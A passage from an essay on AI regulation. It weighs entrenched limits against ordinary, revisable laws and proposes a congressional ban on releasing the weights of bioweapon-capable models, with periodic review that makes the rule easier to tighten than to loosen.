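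But in all three cases executives or appointed officials relaxed the limit, and no electorate had asked them to. An ordinary law that binds every company would remove Anthropic's reason for giving up its pledge, and a treaty with a normal exit clause could do the same for countries. Neither requires taking the decision away from voters, most of whom tell pollsters they want stricter rules. Advocates of putting limits beyond majority revision can answer that a majority might turn against a limit once it disadvantaged them.

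Those who prefer ordinary legislation reply that a majority that wants to change a limit might be right. People still know little about AI, and a rule written today may guard against the wrong danger, much as early rules on recombinant DNA proved stricter than necessary. Legislators can also tighten an ordinary law as easily as loosen it.

So far, though, legislators have often loosened AI laws before gaining any experience with them. New York removed its prohibition and the EU postponed its high-risk duties before either had taken effect. In May 2026, Colorado similarly replaced its 2024 AI law with a version that EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The November elections may push legislators toward stricter laws. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, although some may have been concerned about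 their electricity bills.

A middle course would combine a firm prohibition with regular chances to correct it. For example, Congress could ban companies from releasing the weights of any model that substantially helped people make biological weapons, and require itself to vote on the rule every three years. The regulator would publish its criteria for judging models. Inspectors would work for the government, so companies could not choose lenient ones. Before each vote, a panel of randomly chosen citizens would study the rule and recommend whether to keep it, and Congress would have to respond.

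If the prohibition expired unless Congress renewed it, a deadlock would end it. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed this way in 2004, although polls found that most Americans wanted to keep it. A prohibition that stayed in force until Congress voted to change it would survive a deadlock, even if it had become pointless. Inspectors need something reliable to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's proposal for a federal law on similar grounds, arguing that the proposal's audits and risk evaluations depend on prerequisites it does not state.

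The most serious problem with the middle course is that one bad review could permanently defeat the prohibition. A company could release a dangerous model the day after Congress lifted the ban, and no later Congress could recall it. Companies would prepare for each review with lobbyists and advertising, while the citizens' panel would disband after each one. Someone who shares Nick Bostrom's fear of irreversible errors would therefore see every review as a risk.

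Congress could reduce that risk by making the rule easier to tighten than to loosen. The rule might let the regulator add a dangerous ability to the list at once and take comments later, but require it to wait a year and consult a citizen panel before removing one. The select agent program has sometimes worked this way. Officials added the hybrid SARS viruses at once but took nearly five years to remove Brucella.
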